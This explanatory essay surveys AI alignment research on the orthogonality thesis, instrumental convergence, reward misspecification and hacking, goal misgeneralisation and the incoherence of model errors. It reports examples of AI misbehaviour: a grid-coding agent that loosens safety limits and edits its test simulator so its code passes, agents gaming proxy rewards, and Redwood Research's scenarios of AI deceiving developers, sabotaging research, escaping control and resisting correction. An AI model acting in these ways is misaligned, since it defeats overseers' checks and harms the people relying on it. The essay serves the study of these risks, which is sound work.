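### Goals that change as a mind learns

On the orthogonality thesis, a reflecting machine's goals could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order they can settle in only one place. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the number of such places might lie in between. There might be a few dozen, in which case designers would need to start the machine near a good one.

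Some critics defend an intermediate view, the obliqueness thesis, which holds that values are neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined by it, much as an oblique line is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another. People state their goals in terms of concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Suppose a monk's final goal is to save souls from hell, and he then stops believing in souls. He might devote himself to people's happiness, to their dignity, or to nothing in particular. His goal has to change, even though none of his desires gave him a reason to change it. A paperclip maximiser would face a milder version of the problem if it adopted a physics without solid objects. But the critics do not expect all minds to reach the same goals, because the standard theories of ideal reasoning do not specify a utility function.

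Defenders of the thesis can accept most of this. The monk's goal was confused, but a goal such as winning at chess would survive almost any discovery about physics. So the range of goals may narrow as capability rises, which Bostrom's "more or less" allows for. The argument is more worrying for designers, who might give a machine a good goal and find that it interprets the goal differently after learning more.

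The separation looks easy in the hospital planner because its search and its objective are different parts of the program, but many trained systems do not have such separate parts. According to a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive*, machine learning has favoured systems that learn directly from reward how to act, because they avoid the computation that planning requires, though they are less general. If a hospital trained such a system to discharge patients, engineers would have to retrain it to serve recoveries, rather than just swap one column of a table for another. This counts against the idea that engineers can replace any machine's goal at will, but a second system trained on recoveries could be just as capable.

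Critics who follow the philosopher Nick Land think the change has a direction. They expect competition to turn resources, better reasoning and other means that serve most goals into ends. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating its goal into its latest theory of the world. A rival that wants capability for its own sake doesn't have to do this work, so it should eventually win.

The obvious reply is that the paperclip maximiser can spend its first thousand years growing exactly as its rival does. Its extra work may amount to storing a definition and occasionally consulting it, though nobody has measured how much work that takes. A machine that got far enough ahead might also face no serious competition. Land's followers answer that keeping control for ever would itself demand more and more intelligence, but a machine can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. They also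 cite human beings, who evolved to leave descendants and went on to invent contraception and study the early universe. This example supports their claim that goals can drift, but it also suggests that selection controls final goals only loosely, which is a problem for an argument that relies on selection.

Land's followers dispute only the practical reading of the thesis, and they do not claim that the machines that survive would be kind. If they are right, those machines will pursue power for its own sake.

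*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason why values and knowledge might be inseparable. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than there are particles in the universe. Any mind must ignore almost everything, and the paper argues that values determine what it notices, as when an animal notices food. A machine with one rigid goal would lack this filter. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes and nesting birds, then find the best defence against each.

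A good reply to this argument is that chess programs cannot examine every sequence of moves either, so they estimate which positions are promising, with winning as their only aim. A planner needs a filter suited to its goal, but nothing in the argument shows that the filter must include concern for people. Similarly, the owner of a paperclip factory can start work without a complete list of obstacles.

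The paper is more persuasive about language models, which learn facts and human values from the same texts. In it, Francis Heylighen gives the example of a model that designs a paperclip factory and would never suggest feeding it human flesh. But he also says that these models take their goals from their users, and users can have bad goals. He warns that machines selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, so the paper does not rule out capable machines with dangerous goals.

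### Whether rational agents need goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) argues that rational people act by taking part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or a craft, each of which has its own standards of doing well. It rejects the assumption, shared by most people on both sides of the debate, that rational people direct their actions at final goals.

The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. Someone devoted to mathematics wants it to flourish and helps it do so by doing good work, so it is hard to say whether a fine proof is a means or an end. The essay's formula for this pattern is to "promote x x-ingly", as when a person spreads kindness by being kind.

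The pattern matters when other methods would work better. A scientist who wanted only to spread the truth might bribe or threaten people who rejected it, but one committed to science as a practice publishes the evidence and lets others judge it. Publishing also protects science from the scientist's own mistakes, since colleagues can reject a bad paper more easily than undo a successful campaign of bribery.

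The essay turns the formula into a rule for choosing actions. Each action gets one score for how kind it is and a second, with a lower maximum, for how much kindness the agent can expect to show later as a result. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3. A cruel act that scores 1 for kindness can total at most 4, so it loses to an ordinary kind act that scores 6 for kindness and 0 for later effects. But a slightly less kind act that scores 5.5 and 2 would beat them both with a total of 7.5.

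This rule is a sensible way to stop an agent from doing terrible things for the sake of a better future. It is also an objective, since the agent picks the action with the highest total. The essay describes an unusual and attractive kind of goal, but does not show that rational agents can do without goals.

The pattern can also serve bad practices. Older students who humiliate new ones often produce students who will do the same next year, and so promote cruelty cruelly. The essay requires a practice to be good at sustaining itself, which may favour kindness over cruelty in many settings. But it accepts that some opposites of excellence also spread themselves, and that agents which simply maximise a quantity may be a natural kind. The orthogonality thesis, read as a claim about what is possible, therefore still stands.

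The essay also challenges the practical reading, arguing that training should produce stable practices more easily than stable maximisers because each success reinforces the behaviour that led to it. A government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy, for example, may find that the police come to serve themselves. This is a plausible prediction about training, but the essay supports it with analogies.

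Another problem is deciding where a practice ends. An AI mathematician might regard seizing the world's computers as part of doing mathematics, and an AI marriage counsellor might neglect everyone except its clients. The essay's answer is that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern every practice. A commenter on *Aligning to virtues* objects that words like "duty" leave too much open, since people can feel a duty to the worst person or system. Another reader, commenting on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, complains that this approach forbids outsiders to impose standards on a practice but imposes human virtues on machines. Most people would happily impose kindness on a powerful machine, but they would do so because kindness is good for people, whether or not it came naturally to the machine.

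### From "could" to "probably will"

Critics also accuse defenders of the thesis of arguing that a capable machine could have a terrible goal, then relying on the much stronger claim that it probably will. The word "orthogonal" may encourage this, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes Bostrom's best-known scenario and writes that the machine's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's.

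One argument for the stronger claim is that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a machine's goal will almost certainly be incompatible with it. This treats the goal as if it were chosen at random. Most ways of piling up bricks do not make a house, yet builders regularly produce houses, and nearly all developers want machines that people can live with. Machines that learn from people may also pick up human motives, and it may be hard to build a machine that understands social life without giving it something like social feelings.

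Defenders can reply that the thesis was never meant to establish likelihood by itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists it separately from the claim that it is difficult to give a machine the intended values, and says he is unsure how difficult this will be. Bostrom's point about simple goals is one reason to expect difficulty. Another is that a machine's goals may become apparent only when it has the power to act on them, so its builders may be unable to check them beforehand.

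The critics are right that a forecast needs evidence about how people build machines, but this does not show that designers will succeed.

### How far random goals favour seeking power

A machine with random goals would be dangerous only if it also sought power, which the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts it would do. Two philosophers have used decision theory to test that prediction.

J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to invent new technology first.

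Gallow imagines an agent called Sia with random desires. She assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. These values are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. Sia also cares about how a result comes about, so two different acts never lead to the same outcome. Gallow proves that for any two acts, such as seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

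With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that the value of each outcome follows the same bell curve. The average of two values varies less than a single value does, so the coin toss is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. Her chances of choosing the three options are about 35, 35 and 30 percent. If the third option instead gave thousands of outcomes a small chance each, its value would almost always be close to average. It would be best only when A and B both fell below average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that with n options, the chance of choosing any one of them is never below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

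This gives Sia a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow finds two other biases, one of which is towards choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers her 100 different prizes, one a day, and she may keep only one, there is a 1 percent chance that the first is her favourite, so she will nearly always let it go and wait.

The other bias is towards keeping her own desires. Suppose she can later choose X or Y if she keeps them, but will certainly choose Y if she changes them. Keeping them is best if either of its two possible outcomes is better than the single outcome of changing them. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the chance of that is two in three.

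Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He gives an example in which Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. She tends to play, because that opens up more possible plans. The example shows that favouring choices is not the same as protecting one's life, but it is contrived, because staying alive usually keeps choices open.

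A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his cases includes gathering resources early and spending them later on whatever the agent wants. The reader expected most random agents to gather resources first if such a game were long enough. Gallow replied that more plans would begin by gaining power, but those plans would also leave more to chance, and he did not know which of these two biases would be stronger.

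Tarsney examines cases like the reader's more directly. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is a probability for each possible outcome. His random agents can have any goals, as long as they aren't indifferent among all outcomes, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one they want. He then compares pairs of positions such an agent could choose between.

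| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every result the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger |
| It extends the range of results in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger |
| It offers more only after some outcomes swap places | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger |
| It extends the range in every direction only after some outcomes swap places | Is more likely to choose the stronger |

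The result in the top row holds because the best outcome available in the weaker position is also available in the stronger one, which sometimes offers something better. Tarsney applies this to survival. A living agent can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. It can also get other outcomes, so survival gives it more power.

Much of the disagreement with Gallow depends on Tarsney's decision to treat being dead and being alive but idle as the same outcome. Sia, an agent with random desires, might care about the difference, and she is as likely to prefer one as the other. A machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world would be indifferent between them, so Tarsney's simplification suits it better. The case for power-seeking is therefore stronger for agents that care about results in the world than for agents that might care about anything.

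Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, and each of the others then has a one-sixth chance. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

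| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the second wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which position offers more of the power a random agent will want unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

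These complications matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining the power to bring about almost anything it wants. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want that much power, unless its other prospects were already excellent or getting the power required a very large sacrifice. If machines instead face many strong rivals, as people do, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Agents can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and none will give way.

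Gallow concludes that philosophical reasoning alone cannot settle how dangerous future systems will be, and asks for research into what desires they are likely to have. Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But he does not argue that real machines will have anything like random goals, and he allows that their actual goals might lead them to avoid power or use it well.

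## Why greater capability can make a flawed objective more harmful

An optimiser often pushes things its objective leaves out to extremes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned. Suppose someone tells a self-driving taxi only to reach the airport as fast as possible. Comfort, fuel and the safety of cyclists aren't part of that objective, so giving up any amount of them to save one second counts as an improvement. A fast taxi that predicts traffic well has many more chances to make that trade than one with a weak engine and an old map.

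### What happens to the things an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that objective as far as possible.

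Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. The figures below are illustrative but follow these rules, and none of the four can fall below zero.

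| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does what the designers hoped, because revenue and engagement start so low that raising them is worth some loss of diversity and well-being. But in the last step, the proxy gains 0.1 and total utility falls by 1.9. A weaker optimiser that got stuck halfway would have resulted in higher total utility.

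Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes ever settle at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy to the limit will bring people down to or below any given level of utility, however low. The theorem holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than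 that level. This is usually because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of revenue, for example, adds less and less value for the resources it uses.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Its model makes every attribute compete for the same resources, whereas many good things reinforce each other, as when healthier workers also produce more. It also assumes that nobody changes the proxy and that the robot never stops. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds however the robot searches and whichever attributes the designers leave out.

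### Which proxies are safe

Designers might try to avoid the problem by choosing a better proxy, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least while the robot must either clean a room or leave it, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower for the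 owner.

Even that proxy fails once the robot can act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. On average, the proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random. Two reward functions are then an unhackable pair only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score, which is safe only because it leaves the robot nothing to optimise.

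The proof resembles Ramsey's method of measuring preferences with gambles, and is easiest to see for a robot that can toss a coin once and then stick to one policy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. Under each reward, any other policy is worth the same as some gamble between those two. If a policy is worth a 60 percent chance of the best under the proxy but a 40 percent chance under the true reward, then a gamble with even odds is worse than that policy by the proxy and better by the true reward. There are no such conflicts only if each policy has the same percentage under both rewards, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem covers them too.

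*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. A pair of reward functions is hackable if they disagree about how to rank any two policies, even if no training process would ever reach either policy. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy wouldn't reward that solution. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the definition easier to satisfy by applying it to just two policies, an optimised one and a reference one. The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that most proxies will fail.

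A small error in a proxy can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy's only error is a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again. Pursuing the goal therefore yields an average of about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there and never reach the goal.

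### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to put into an objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

Marklund and colleagues start by contrasting two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network knows nothing about the world or what people want, so it will fall over and lie there. A robot that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary goal will rearrange everything to suit that goal, and may leave the world unrecognisable to people. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. Random behaviour is therefore safe in their model, and the danger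 comes from competence.

They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if its objective carries at least this many bits of information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the easiest outcome and averaging over the worlds it might face |
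| T | The safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is 1 |
| B | The true value of pursuing the best goal anyone could pick without knowing what people want, plus half its standard deviation |

The part in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The formula includes the factor 1/p because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. If T is 0.5, B is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte. That is roughly as much text as a novel, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need vastly more. They suggest that describing one complete outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

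The bound therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. It also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, although a person who knows that a blackout in one town is bad can infer that a blackout in the next town would be bad too. A second version of the theorem lets groups of outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would lower the bound only a little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But if one group were "everything stays much as it is", a capable agent could nearly always attain it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would almost vanish.

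In their electricity grid example, a company scores a coding agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that could barely write working code would have done neither. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

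### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse when trained on flawed objectives. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these proxies and then measured how well the agents did on the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation.

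| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Counts acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Counts lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Counts harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
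| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. In four of these, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different.

In one traffic case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and an agent controls some of the cars. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed, which seems similar. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, and the cars on the highway slow down a little to make room. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges and all ten travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the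 ramp and the other nine travel at 30, the average is 27, so the proxy is higher even though the tenth car never completes its commute.

Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong, and a trend line through their results would not have predicted the change. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector they reported did poorly on at least one task.

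The researchers also tested other kinds of capability. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, bigger networks did not lower the true reward. Longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but eventually lowered the true reward.

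The harmless cases are just as informative. In one, the proxy rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they collected points by passing checkpoints. The skill that raised the proxy also raised the score. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

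Two of the five failures are debatable. The larger pandemic agents imposed restrictions earlier, and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules before any visible outbreak may cause unrest. In the glucose case, the larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall, though many patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk. The traffic results are harder to dispute. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so the rate of five in nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes would cause harm.

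### Optimising a learned reward too far

Developers of language models often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, instead of writing the reward by hand. They then optimise the language model for a high score from the reward model, which is a proxy for what people prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise such a proxy too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

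They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. The gold score R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance between the optimised model and the original. It is defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the gains later reverse. The score starts at zero, so a negative score means the optimised model's answers are worse than the original model's.

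Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises to 1 at a distance of 2, falls back to 0 at a distance of 4, and is negative after that. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, but over a longer distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

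Noise explains part of the shortfall. The top-scoring answer out of thousands probably owes some of its score to luck. But under simple assumptions, noise would only slow the improvement in the gold score, and the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after the extra words stop helping.

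Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Capability is therefore different from optimisation pressure, and a bigger model doesn't automatically exploit its reward more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow their curves.

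*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much difference extra data makes. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicted. Under the same theory, developers should let the divergence grow only in proportion to the logarithm itself. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only about doubles its logarithm. More feedback does make further optimisation safe, but the amount needed rises rapidly.

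### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its designers have rewarded exactly what they wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

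During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same reward. In a new situation, the agent kept its abilities but used them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores badly on the reward that trained it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The part of the network that estimates future reward had given its highest values to positions next to the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

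Other experiments produced the same kind of failure. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent received a reward only for opening chests, which it needed to collect keys to do. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

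An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skills altogether, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it accurately around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far below zero, even though it could observe the penalties as they arrived. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

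A flawed objective can do more harm in a capable system because bad outcomes often take skill to reach. For example, an agent meant to visit a set of spheres in a certain order will rarely visit them all in a wrong order if it moves about clumsily. Incompetence can still kill people, as bad drivers show, but an incompetent system usually fails early and visibly. A system that has kept its skills can overcome obstacles that would otherwise have limited the damage.

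More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had designed the test. Designers of a general-use system would have to guess which of the many things that stayed constant in training will change later. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books restaurants for a user before a pandemic and keeps pushing restaurants during it. They also say that most of their cases were built to display the problem, so the experiments show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

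### Three ways capability raises the risk

So far the objective has stayed fixed while capability increased, but in practice other things change too. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three mechanisms.

Greater capability can make a flawed objective more harmful for three reasons. First, a bad goal may become more likely, because systems that can do more reasoning in a form people can't read have a better chance of deceiving their developers without being caught in training or testing. Second, people give capable systems more to do and may supervise them less. A program that runs a company's servers well saves so much money that its owners will be tempted to stop checking its work. Third, a more capable system might succeed at sabotaging research unnoticed, escaping from a company's control or taking power from people who resist,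 all of which are too difficult for a weak system.

The mechanisms require different precautions. Tests for hidden goals address the likelihood of a bad goal, while limits on access reduce the damage a system could do whatever its goal is. Their effects also multiply, so if the chance of a bad goal, the number of opportunities and the chance of success each doubled, the expected number of successful attempts would rise eightfold.

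Redwood Research's guesses, which it considers very uncertain, are that if a company took no special precautions, an AI that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a total risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 percent for a tenfold speed-up and 25 percent for a system just able to automate the research completely. Redwood therefore expects risk to grow faster than usefulness.

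### When more capability helps

Greater capability helps when the plans that only a strong optimiser can find are also good by the measure people care about. An objective guarantees this if it ranks all plans exactly as people would. A flawed proxy can also be good enough when the same skill serves both the proxy and the true aim, as the Riverraid agents show.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective is also safe if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The robot's score then rises only when people's utility does, provided that the score values the included attributes as people do. But designers would need a way to protect things they haven't thought of.

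People can also keep updating the objective. On the recommendation site, the objective should start with revenue and engagement, because a small investment in either adds more to total utility than the same investment in the other two attributes. Once all four attributes reach 5, no exchange between them increases total utility, and the designers should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates of this kind produce steady gains if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. A faster machine makes it harder for people to react in time, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

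Designers can also limit how hard the machine optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information designers can supply, some objective combined with some moderate level of optimisation does better than acting in ignorance, as long as some of the policies that look best beforehand really are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't specify the right level. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak of their curves only because they had a gold model to consult. Developers who rely on real people instead have to keep paying for new judgements to know when to stop optimising.

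Capability also helps when a system uses it to work out what people want. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the results got worse. A system that understands people better could likewise notice that nobody wants a car stranded on a ramp, but this improves its behaviour only if its objective gives weight to that. The system must also let people correct its objective, and instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that a more capable system with a fixed goal would be better at preventing such correction.

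## Whether language models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by incoherence

The video-game agent that ran past the coin failed by skilfully and consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The argument from neutrality to danger assumes that far more capable systems will also pursue something consistently. But a system might fail differently on every attempt, without serving any goal. A hospital planner that closed files one month, cured patients the next and then lost its records could still do harm, but it would be unlikely to carry out a long plan to resist its managers.

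Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is consistent and how much is inconsistent. In a summary of the work, they illustrate the inconsistent kind with an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

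error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its answers scatter but are right on average.

For programming tasks, a run scores 1 on each automatic test its code passes and 0 on each test it fails. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score. Suppose a task has four tests and four models attempt it many times.

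| Model | What it fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fourth test, every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | One test each time, each equally often | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| C | All four tests, every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Each test once in 100 attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Models A and B fail equally often. But B passes each test three times out of four, so its average score on each is 0.75. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

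Error-incoherence is easy to misread. Model C is useless but perfectly coherent, and model D has the highest error-incoherence of the four even though it is nearly perfect. With this scoring, a model that passes every test equally often has an error-incoherence equal to its pass rate, so a high figure may mean only that a good model has few consistent errors left.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

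Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

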